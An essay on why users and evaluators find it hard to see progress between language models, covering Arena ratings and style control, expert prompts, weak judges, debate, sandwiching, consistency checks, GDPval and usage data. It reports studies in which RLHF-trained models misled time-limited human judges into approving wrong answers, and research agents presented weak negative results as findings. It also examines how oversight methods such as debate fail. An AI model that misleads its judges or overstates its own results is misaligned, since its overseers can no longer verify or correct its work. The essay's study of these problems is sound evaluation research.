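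It does this with the Bradley–Terry model, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains in describing one of the site's rankings. Each model gets a single rating, $R$, and the chance that voters prefer model A to model B depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the scale that Arena uses,

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

This is the Rasch curve with a rival model in place of a task. A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the ratings imply that A would usually beat C, even if nobody has compared them directly. The win rate is 64% with a lead of 100 points and 50.7% with a lead of 5 points. Arena publishes confidence intervals with the ratings because a small lead may be due to chance.

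Giving a model a single rating assumes that it is equally strong on all prompts, or at least that an average is good enough. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick presents a system that predicts separate ratings for each prompt. Frick reports that these ratings capture the differences between models better than the averaged ranking. Arena also ranks models by category, such as coding or creative writing, using the same calculation on a subset of conversations.

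Companies can also train models to win votes, because developers can learn what kind of answer tends to win even though Arena's voters can't see the models' names. Soon after GPT-4.5's release, Karpathy complained that AI developers were fitting their models to Arena, partly by using its rankings in training. In April 2025, in a statement that Willison reproduced, the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model it submitted was customised for human preference. They changed their policies in response.

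### How style and length sway votes

A voter who can't check the content, or who sees two correct answers, may choose a long answer with headings and bullet points because it looks thorough. The developer of the GPT-5 site dealt with this by telling both models to be brief and plain. Arena lets models answer in their usual style and later corrects the ratings for length and formatting, which it calls style control.

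The correction adds style to the Bradley–Terry model. In simplified form, with $r$ for the models' ratings on a logarithmic scale and $x$ for a measure of style such as length,

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = (r_A - r_B) + \beta\,(x_A - x_B)$$

Arena estimates the ratings and $\beta$ together. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, $\beta$ is positive, and a model that wins mainly because its answers are longer gets a lower rating than it otherwise would. For example, if one model beats another 60% of the time, and its extra length alone would produce that win rate against an equally good model, style control gives both the same rating. In practice, Arena includes several features, including length and the use of headings, lists and bold text.

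The method can correct too much, because an extra paragraph may contain the warning that makes an answer useful, yet the calculation can attribute the votes it wins to length. It can also correct too little, because it doesn't adjust for anything left out of $x$. Newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, so LMArena developed a similar control for sentiment. If each generation of models has a different tone, people's taste in tone can look like a change in quality.

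### General and expert prompts

If easy prompts hide progress, the gap between older and newer models should grow when people ask harder questions. Arena introduced a ranking for hard prompts in 2024. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes it as a response to interest in prompts that push the limits of current models. In November 2025, Arena added a more selective ranking, Arena Expert, which uses only the hardest prompts from expert users, about 5.5% of all prompts according to Local AI Master.

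LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the expert ratings with the general ones, using data from December 1, 2025. It covered 139 models with ratings of at least 1,300 and applied style control. Forty-two were "thinking" models, which write out reasoning before they answer. It gave each model an "expert advantage", its rating on expert prompts minus its rating on general ones. The median was +15 for thinking models and −9 for the others. That 24-point difference is modest, enough to raise a model's win rate from 50% to about 53%.

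Some individual models moved much further. On general prompts, xAI's Grok 4.1 was rated 1,465 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 1,460. By Lee's rule, detecting that gap reliably would take about 51,000 votes. On expert prompts, Opus rose to 1,545 and Grok fell to 1,440, a gap that would take about 120 votes to detect. This is an extreme case, since Opus had the highest expert advantage of any model, but it shows that a general ranking can almost completely hide a difference that matters to some users.

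Easy prompts do more than compress the differences between models, though. If that were their only effect, harder prompts would widen every gap without changing the order, and Opus and Grok would have stayed fairly close, with Grok slightly ahead. Instead, their ratings moved in opposite directions. The two models must therefore differ in more than one respect, such as technical skill and conversational appeal, and these must affect the ratings differently on the two sets of prompts.

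Comparing generations bears more directly on whether people can see progress. The last column below shows how much the newer model's lead over the older one changes when experts write the prompts.

| Developer | Older models' expert advantage | Newer models' expert advantage | Change in the newer models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: −29 to −39 | GPT-5 series, o3 and o4 models: +14 to +35 | Grows by 43 to 74 points |
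| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus and 3.5 models: −5 to −15 | Claude Opus 4.5, non-thinking: +85 | Grows by 90 to 100 points |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 models: +14 to +40 | Gemini 3 Pro: +9 | Shrinks by 5 to 31 points |
| xAI | Grok 4: +22 | Grok 4.1: −25 | Shrinks by 47 points |

As the claim predicts, the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models have a larger lead over the older ones on expert prompts than on the general mix. A change of 43 to 74 points would turn an even vote into a win rate of 56% to 60%, so GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o was probably easier to see on expert prompts. The newer Google and xAI models have a smaller lead on expert prompts. This doesn't mean that experts preferred the older models. The newer ones may have improved on both sets of prompts, but the improvement was more visible to ordinary users. The generations that support the claim are also further apart than those that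 contradict it, which may explain part of the difference.

Reasoning before answering isn't the whole explanation either. The thinking version of Opus 4.5 gained about 52 points from expert prompts, but the non-thinking version gained more. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early thinking model, lost 11 points.

Arena's expert ranking also combines harder tasks with better judges, because the person who writes a prompt votes on the answers. In every profession examined in a Scale Labs study, specialists asked harder questions than other people did, and 61.2% of medical professionals' questions about their own field were highly difficult. A wider gap between older and newer models on expert prompts could mean that the tasks were hard enough to reveal the difference, or that the voters were better able to tell which answer was right. Separating these explanations would require experts and ordinary users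 to vote on each other's prompts.

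## Experiments with judges who know less than the model

The doctoral-level science questions in Lovely's TIME essay come from the GPQA benchmark. Rein and colleagues had specialists in biology, physics and chemistry write its 448 four-option multiple-choice questions, then tested experts and non-experts on them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes their results. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they spent an average of more than 30 minutes online per question. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting problems they recognised in retrospect.

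These scores suggest how well a layperson could choose between two models' answers to such questions. A score of 34% is what someone would get by knowing the answers to 12% of the questions and guessing the rest. Suppose a voter recognises the right answer on a share $k$ of prompts and otherwise picks at random. The newer model's preference margin is then

$$\delta = \frac{k\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})}{2}$$

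where $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$ are the two models' success rates. On the hard tasks in the Rasch example, each release raised the success rate by 38 points, and voters who always recognised the right answer needed about 73 votes to show that the newer model was better. With $k = 0.12$ the margin falls to 0.023, and they would need about 5,000. Experts who score 65% have a $k$ of 0.53 and would need about 255.

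This assumes that judging an answer is no easier than finding it. A real voter also reads the models' explanations, which may lead them toward the right answer or away from it, and GPQA's human scores don't measure which happens more often. OpenAI's o1 also overtook the experts, so a specialist who judges a newer model's answers from memory would probably get fewer of the questions right than the model.

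### Too little time to check

A judge may know enough to check an answer but not have time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw a model's choice, its argument and the passage, which ran to several thousand words. Readers without a time limit had agreed on the correct answers, so the questions were within human ability. The judges were still wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

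In a similar task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged whether programs were correct. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases, but they misjudged 31% of the programs. In a pilot study they had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, whereas the benchmark used about 34. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with whether the programs were correct (0.49), so agreement between judges is not proof that they are right. After the experimenters trained the models on signals of human approval, the judges approved more of the answers, although hardly more were correct, and were often confident about wrong ones.

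The models in that experiment were small, with about 7 billion parameters, so the error rates don't carry over directly to 2026 models. I expect a stronger model's mistakes to be fewer and harder to find, but the experiment doesn't test that.

Developers often use another model as the judge, which has plenty of time but may lack the necessary knowledge. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested this with six systems' answers to 755 questions about research on perovskite solar cells. Only 20.4% of the answers were right. Without an answer key, Claude Opus rejected 30.7% of the right answers. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model, accepted 45.7% of the wrong answers and put the systems' accuracy at 48.4%. These figures imply that it accepted about 59% of the right answers, only 13 points more than its rate for wrong ones. By the formula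 in the section on measurement theory, a real gain of ten points would raise the accuracy measured by such a judge by only 1.3 points. Giving the judges eight passages from the literature couldn't solve the problem, because many questions asked for a median or an extreme value across a large number of papers.

### Debate before a lay judge

One proposed remedy is to have a second model argue against the first. In a debate, experimenters give each model one of two candidate answers to a question, and the model must defend its answer whether or not it is true. The models argue for a fixed number of rounds, each seeing the other's arguments from earlier rounds, and then a judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer. Proponents hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so that a judge who could not have found an error will recognise it when an opponent points it out.

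*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best result for human judges. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges couldn't. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. With a single adviser, which argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half, they were right 78% of the time, and with a debate, 88%. They were also more accurate when they were more confident. They gave verdicts with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

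More persuasive debaters made machine judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) similarly found that training debaters raised a machine judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training single advisers brought no such benefit. One-turn debates, which were too short for rebuttals, worked as well as two-turn debates. The judge may therefore have gained mainly from seeing the case for both answers side by side, and less from the debaters exposing each other's mistakes.

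Khan and colleagues' result depends on a tool that checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones for the judge. Without it, they point out, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story, and a judge who had never read the original could not have known. Such a check is rarely possible for real questions, because few of them can be settled by a short text.

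Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in a setting closer to ordinary use. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. They recruited 507 people in total and balanced each group so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

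Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. With a single adviser, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people, too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

Combining people's verdicts improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants afterwards and counted each group's votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was again informative, though less so than with the stories. Of the participants who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right.

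Debate did not reliably help machine judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels made up of copies of one model, a judge who disagreed with all the others gave up a right answer more often than it corrected a wrong one.

The two human experiments probably differ more because of the evidence available than because of the models. Claude Opus 4.5 is far stronger than the GPT-4-Turbo that Khan and colleagues used, yet people who judged its debates were much less accurate. Earlier work that Carro and colleagues review supports this explanation, since debate has helped most when the debaters had a source that the judge lacked and otherwise has not consistently beaten letting the judge answer alone.

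All these experiments also guarantee that one of the two answers is right. A user comparing two chatbots has no such guarantee. If neither model proposes the correct answer, perhaps because both share a false belief, the judge of a debate can only choose between two wrong answers.

### Checking the aid itself

To test whether an aid works, researchers need someone who can mark the results. "Sandwiching" makes this possible by using a subject on which the model knows more than the non-experts in the study but less than experts. The non-experts answer questions with the aid, without consulting the experts. The experts then check the answers, or the researchers compare them with an answer key that experts wrote. Researchers measure success by how much of the gap between unaided non-experts and experts the aid closes.

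Khan and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern if people who could read the story count as the experts. They would have scored at least 89%, while the unaided judges scored 60%. Debate raised the judges' score to 88%, which closed 70% of the gap if the readers would have scored 100%, or 97% if they would have scored 89%. The single adviser closed between 45% and 62% of the gap. Another such test could use GPQA's scores of 34% and 65% as its lower and upper ends, provided the model's own score fell between them.

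The method stops working once the model overtakes the experts, because nobody can then do the checking. It also can't reveal errors that the experts share. People can still use an aid that passed the test at a lower level, but they have to assume that it keeps working, which there is some reason to doubt. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four oversight games, including debate, in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength.

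### Breaking an answer into parts

A person who can't judge a whole answer may be able to judge its pieces. The tenant from the first section has two replies about her deposit that reach opposite conclusions. She can ask each model to list the claims its conclusion depends on: that the statute exists, that it covers her kind of lease, that the landlord missed a deadline, and that missing it means he must pay. She can look up the first claim and check the third against her own letters. If either is false, she can reject that argument without knowing any law.

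Each test case the student programmers wrote turned a hard question (is this program correct?) into an easy one (does it give the right output here?), but they wrote too few, so they never tried most of the inputs that would have broken a program. Wen and colleagues had no group that worked without tests, so we can't tell from the 31% error rate how much the tests helped.

False alarms also accumulate. If a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound claim, and these mistakes are independent, she would reject about 40% of sound answers that contain ten claims. She could be more lenient, but then she would miss more errors.

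Even a perfect check of every part would miss whatever the list leaves out, such as an exception to the statute that neither reply mentions. The parts may also be true without supporting the conclusion, and seeing that can take expertise the judge lacks. A long argument may have a flaw in one step out of hundreds that neither the judge nor an opposing model can find. Debate researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and Carro and colleagues mention theoretical work on preventing it.

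### Contradictions among a model's own answers

Consistency checks don't require anyone to know a right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, start from several questions whose true answers must stand in a known relation to one another. They ask a model each question separately and see whether its answers stand in that relation. In their notation, a model $f$ is consistent if

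$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

where $P$ is a relation among the questions and $Q$ is the relation that must then hold among the answers. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it has to give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A lower figure proves that one of the two forecasts is wrong, though it doesn't reveal which.

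Chess engines made a good first test because they already play far better than people. Fluri and colleagues used Leela Chess Zero, which rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling doesn't change the game. In 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. Its estimate fell to zero after that move, which let White force checkmate. Goedecke, who says he is a weak player, could catch that mistake without understanding the position.

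Consistency checks can also show progress to people who can't judge the individual answers. Fluri and colleagues asked two OpenAI models for forecasts, nearly all about events that nobody could yet verify. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. They also tried telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 told to consider the opposite |
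|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording the question leaves the forecast alone | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Totals never fall over time, and record times never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 was more consistent on every check, but someone who read only one forecast from each model could not have seen the difference. As the last column shows, the instruction nearly eliminated one kind of contradiction but did not reduce the others. Training a model to pass particular checks might therefore improve its score on them without making it a more coherent forecaster.

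The greatest weakness of consistency checks is that consistent answers can still be wrong, so passing a check is only weak evidence of accuracy, even though failing one proves an error. A model that gave every event a 50% chance would perfectly pass the checks for opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule, but its forecasts would contain no information about the future. A model with a mistaken but coherent view of medicine or law would also pass.

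Violations also become harder to find as a model improves. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before each rating, it failed the checks between a third and a seventh as often. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many serious failures when an algorithm looked for difficult boards as when they picked boards at random. Using an algorithm this way delays the point at which the checks find nothing, but the checks still miss errors that are consistent.

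### Judges with special knowledge

Instead of helping a layperson judge a model's work, researchers can find a judge who knows more. Proofs suit this approach because a mathematician can often follow a proof that they couldn't have found. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that official graders at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad had marked its model's solutions by the same criteria as the students' and given them 35 of 42 points. The organisers have a solution to every problem before the contest, so the graders were working within their knowledge. They could probably still recognise correct proofs from much stronger models, but the exam can't show any improvement beyond the maximum score of 42.

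Most work has no proof to check. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of tasks that professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, supplied from their own work. Others in the same occupation then compared the models' work with a human professional's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally named itself.

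GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o was much larger in GDPval than in the public poll, where only a slight majority preferred it. GDPval's graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's in 12.5% of comparisons and GPT-5's in 39.0%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with ties counted as losses, GPT-5 would beat GPT-4o about 82% of the time. The graders knew more than the poll's voters, but they also had longer tasks, and GPT-5 could reason before it answered, which the poll had not allowed, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the judges. Still, people with suitable tasks and enough time could see an improvement that was barely visible in short chats.

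Seeing progress this way is expensive. A first review took 109 minutes on average and cost \$86 at median wages, compared with 404 minutes and \$361 for doing the task. OpenAI's published set has 220 tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. If every review took as long as the first, testing one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about \$170,000.

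Pairs of graders agreed 71% of the time. If one piece of work is really better and graders make independent mistakes, each grader would choose it about 82% of the time. This estimate is rough because some disagreements are about taste and graders may share prejudices. An automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another, but it did worse on the work of OpenAI's more capable models.

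Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, went further and chose judges who had spent months on the exact question. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days, \$3,000 of model use and web access, but couldn't look up the papers' unpublished findings. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

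They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, and both scores are rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but dropped promising ideas after small tests and presented weak negative results as findings. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers failed in much the same way.

The reviewers knew the subject in detail and could say exactly what was wrong, so a defender of the judge ceiling can't blame these failures on the critics' lack of knowledge. In mid-2026, then, the best judges were still much better than the models at open-ended research. But the experiment doesn't measure progress, because it didn't compare an older model with a newer one. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. For this reason, Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and other records for outsiders to examine.

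The agents also had machine reviewers, which raised many of the same criticisms as the authors. But the reviewers listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the machine reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

| Judges or method | Cost of one judgement | Accuracy or agreement | Where it runs out |
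|---|---|---|---|
| Lay readers of a debate | At least 9 minutes in Khan and colleagues' study | 88% right with verified quotations; 58% in Carro and colleagues' study | When readers can't check the debaters' evidence |
| Consistency checks | Several answers from the model and no human expert | A violation proves an error | When the model's errors no longer contradict one another |
| Professionals in GDPval | 109 minutes, \$86 | 71% agreement | When professionals can't tell which of two good pieces of work is better |
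| Authors of unpublished papers | Days | One score per paper, so no measure of agreement | When an agent's result goes beyond what the authors have learned |

Blind peer review would be cheaper than asking the authors, but it is unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two occasions when NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

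Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval has no upper limit because stronger models can replace the human professional as the standard of comparison. Even then, graders would have to tell two excellent pieces of work apart, and in 2025 they already agreed less often about the more capable models than about the weaker ones.

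## What people ask of models and what changes they report

A task ceiling can explain why so many people see little progress only if most of what they ask is already easy for current models. Altman made roughly this claim about conversation when he said models had "already saturated the chat use case." Crouse (2025), in *Sam Altman Is Already Talking About GPT-6*, took him to mean that chatbots may have stopped getting more capable, but a model can keep improving after it is good enough for ordinary chat. Many users disliked GPT-5, which also gave Altman a reason to blame the task rather than the model. He said GPT-6 would have a better memory and adapt to each user's preferences, which people could notice even if its answers were no more accurate.

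*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated system to classify a sample of conversations up to July 2025, which OpenAI puts at 1.5 million. Nearly 80% of them involved practical guidance, seeking information or writing. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. National Review reports from the same study that about 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching and only 4.2% concerned computer programming. Karpathy saw the most dramatic gains in programming.

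This mix makes a task ceiling plausible, but requests on the same topic can differ in difficulty. "Practical guidance" could mean how to boil an egg or how to contest a tax bill.

### How hard the requests are

Anthropic (2026) came closer to measuring difficulty in the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It had Claude review a million conversations from one week of November 2025 and estimate how long a competent person would need for each task without AI and whether Claude had succeeded.

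| Conversations on Claude.ai | Estimated time without AI | Users who could do the task alone | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday personal tasks | 1.8 hours | 96% | 78% |
| Software development | 3.3 hours | 82% | 61% |
| All conversations | 3.1 hours | Not compared here | 67% |

Success rates fell as tasks got longer. Claude's users are not typical, since about a third of their conversations involved computing or mathematics, but its success rate on personal tasks is still a problem for the claim. Claude apparently failed on more than one in five of these everyday tasks, whereas the middle model in the Rasch example failed on one in 149 for the user with easy tasks. An improvement as large as each step in that example would raise Claude's success rate from 78% to 96%, which people would notice.

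Some of those failures may not have been caused by the model. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) also had a language model label whether conversations achieved their purpose, and then checked the labels by hand. Many of the "incomplete" conversations they examined had no definite task that a better model could have completed. In some, the user only wrote "Hi". People found the labelling difficult too, and two human annotators agreed on only 62% of a test sample. Claude may also have counted plausible wrong answers as successes, which would make the true success rate lower than 78%.

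A language model's difficulty ratings can be very inaccurate. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) compared a model's ratings of quiz questions with students' results in data science courses. The correlation was 0.06, where 1 would mean that both ranked the questions in the same order. Anthropic's measures have more support. Claude's time estimates correlate with the time people spent on software tasks, and its estimates of the education a request requires correlate with the education of people in the relevant jobs. Anthropic calls the measures directionally accurate, so they are more useful for comparing groups of tasks than for showing that an average request takes 3.1 hours.

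*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) defines difficulty in a way that suits the claim better. It grades each query by the smallest model that can solve it, using the best models of August 2025. Models small enough to run on a personal computer solved 28.79% of the chat queries in 2023 and 98.12% in 2025. Progress on those queries would have been obvious over those two years, and less than two percentage points of improvement remain. But the chat results leave out one of the paper's five difficulty levels, which contains the queries that none of the models could solve. Because the remaining queries were chosen partly for being solvable by 2025 models, the high scores don't show how much room for improvement is left in chat as a whole.

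None of the usage records from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft directly measures how often a better model would have given a better result on the same request, which the claim depends on. A company could find out by running a random sample of real requests through its last three models and having qualified people compare the answers. Until someone publishes such a test, the records support the idea that most people ask about everyday matters, but not that current models handle nearly all of those requests well.

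### Whether people bring harder tasks to better models

If most people asked for more as models improved, the task ceiling would explain less of their disappointment.

Hicke and Tomlinson studied how requests to Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot changed between April and September 2024. Users as a group seem to have learned to ask for more over that period. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of requests in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while more complex information gathering rose from 12.7% to 19.2% and requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%.

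Individual users, however, had barely changed. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 people from what was probably their first conversation, and found that the complexity of their messages, judged by sentence length, rose by only 6% to 10%. The changes across all users were about three times as large, mainly because new users arrived with different habits. People who later became heavy users were already asking for more complex and professional work in their early conversations. Over time, people tended to settle into familiar uses and explore less.

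The study ended in September 2024, just as the first models that reason before answering appeared, so it can't show how people respond to a large jump in ability. It does suggest that many people won't discover a new model's abilities on their own. Someone who has only used a chatbot to look up facts will learn little about a model that has become much better at research.

Anthropic's reports cover a period with bigger changes in the models. Anthropic (2026) repeated its measurements in February 2026 for the March edition, after releasing Opus 4.5 and during the week it released Opus 4.6. Tasks on Claude.ai had become slightly easier. The estimated education needed to understand a request fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the estimated time a person would need to do the task without AI fell by about two minutes. Personal use grew from 35% to 42% of conversations as more casual users joined.

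These averages don't show that existing users had lowered their ambitions. Some of the hardest tasks left the sample because programmers were moving their work from the chat site to Claude Code, a programming tool whose traffic Anthropic counts separately. Students in some countries were also on holiday. Newcomers made the average request harder at Microsoft and easier at Anthropic, and neither average shows what a particular person did when a better model came out.

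Long-standing Claude users bring harder work. For each year since a user signed up, the education needed to understand their requests rises by almost a year. Users with at least six months' experience also had a success rate about five percentage points higher than newer users, or four points after Anthropic adjusted for task, model, country and other differences. Experienced users may have learned to use Claude better, but early users were also often technical people with demanding work, and those who found Claude useless had probably left. Hicke and Tomlinson found that heavy users were different from the start, which makes selection a likely explanation for at least some of the gap.

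Some people take on new tasks with AI. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), users in the highest- and lowest-paid occupations reported the largest productivity gains, and most often attributed them to doing new tasks. But a task that is new to a person can still be easy for the model, so this doesn't prove that they had started giving models tasks hard enough to show progress.

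In February, paying Claude users who could choose between cheaper models and Opus, then the most capable class, used Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. On the website, Opus's share of conversations rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra \$10 in the hourly wage associated with a task. Among customers who call Claude from their own software, it rose by 2.8 points. A task ceiling would produce this pattern if users know which tasks need a better model, and automated users should respond more strongly because they can count their failures. Anthropic suggests that most educational tasks may already be fairly easy for the cheaper model, but adds that students may simply be more careful with their usage limits.

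### Weak models and uneven gains

In an April 2026 post, Karpathy attributed the split in opinion about AI to people using old or free models and to gains being concentrated in technical fields. Neither explanation is that people's tasks are too easy to show further progress. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, the people he described as impressed used models such as GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, with tools such as Codex and Claude Code, for professional programming, mathematics or research.

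Willison (2026) discussed a ChatGPT voice mode that gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, two years before he wrote. Many people may use weaker models. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) found that Opus handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code but only 10% of conversations in Anthropic's chat product and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. The other 90% of those conversations could not have revealed an improvement in Opus. The product also matters. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Even among sessions using the same mid-range model, Sonnet, people delegated more of the decisions in Claude Code.

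If progress is concentrated in technical fields, someone who asks for writing or business advice might use the best model available, still get poor answers, and correctly report that little has changed. There is plenty of room for improvement on these tasks, but models have made little progress on them. The three situations can look alike in a casual complaint, but counting failures would distinguish them.

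| Reason for seeing no progress | Failures with the model used now | Failures after a switch to the best model |
|---|---|---|
| The person uses an old or weak model | Many | Far fewer |
| Models improved mainly in other fields | Many | About as many |
| The person has reached a task ceiling | Few | Few |

In his remark, Altman assumes that most chat users belong in the last row. Claude's estimated success rate of 78% on everyday personal tasks suggests that many belong in one of the other two. The first row is the easiest to test, because that only requires giving someone a better model for a few weeks.

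### Two programmers and the same upgrade

Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, describes using early access to Opus 4.5 over a weekend to rework sqlite-utils, his open-source database tool. Over two days, the model did most of the work in 20 sets of changes, which touched 39 files and added 2,022 lines. When his access ended on Sunday evening with a few problems left to solve, he went back to the older Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace.

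Willison says he can't be confident that his work could reveal a difference between the models, and he doesn't conclude that they are equal. He mostly blames himself for no longer having a collection of tasks just beyond what the best models can do. He used to have many, but newer models solved them one by one. He now wants developers to publish example prompts on which the previous model failed and the new one succeeds, which is a sensible request by the standards of item response theory.

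His experience has other possible explanations. The problems left on Sunday evening may have been easier than the earlier ones, or the time he needed to read and approve the changes may have determined how fast the work went. He also switched models only once, and he knew which one he was using.

The software developer Martin Alderson compared the same two models in *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?* and at first noticed "absolutely no difference". After using Opus 4.5 for longer, he realised that he was interrupting it less. He could let it work for an hour or more without a serious mistake, and it completed a large data analysis that would have required close supervision with Sonnet. He estimates that it could work about five times as long as Sonnet before going badly wrong.

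This is one person's impression, but he was indifferent at first, which makes launch-day enthusiasm a less likely explanation. It also fits the prediction that people doing demanding work should think more highly of a better model as they use it. The improvement he describes would be hard to see in individual answers, because it consists of things he no longer has to do. Once most answers are good enough, people may prefer a faster model to a better one. For ordinary questions, Alderson had come to care more about speed than quality, and had gone back from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Sonnet 3.5 although he thought it probably wasn't as good.

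### A score that missed the mistakes models stopped making

Automated records can also miss this kind of improvement. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models by what happens in real working sessions. One of its measures, steerability, originally checked only whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after the user corrected it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company changed the score on September 30 because the newest frontier models needed fewer corrections but got no credit for that.

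Suppose an older model takes 100 turns, the user corrects it 20 times, and it fixes 16 of the mistakes. A newer model also takes 100 turns, but the user corrects it only five times, and it fixes four. Both would score 80% under the old method, although the second user had a much easier time. If the newer model's mistakes were the hardest to fix and it fixed only three, its score would fall to 60% even though it had clearly improved.

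The revised score covers every turn that Arena can judge, so a model gets credit for being right the first time. In this simplified example, the share of turns without a correction rises from 80% to 95%. Arena's actual score also penalises repeated corrections more heavily than a single correction that the model resolves at once.

Arena found a similar flaw in its measure of how well models use a computer's command line. The old score counted how many turns a model took to recover from an error and left out sessions without errors. On October 12 Arena replaced it with a measure of failures per command, which relies on a language model to decide what counts as a failure. Many models' positions changed, though that could be due to the new judge as well as the new formula.

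People's memories, like the old scores, may miss some improvements. A user is likely to remember when a model installed the wrong software, but has nothing in particular to remember when it avoids that mistake. Alderson noticed that he had stopped interrupting only because he used to do it all the time.

### When personality outweighs ability

People judge a model on more than whether it completes their tasks. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the complaints that led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o. Some users said the switch to GPT-5 had broken the way they worked, or suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models. Others missed GPT-4o's personality. One wrote, in a post that received 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

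OpenAI also let people use GPT-5's reasoning mode more and promised to show them which model was answering. Altman said that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake, and that some users were more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology.

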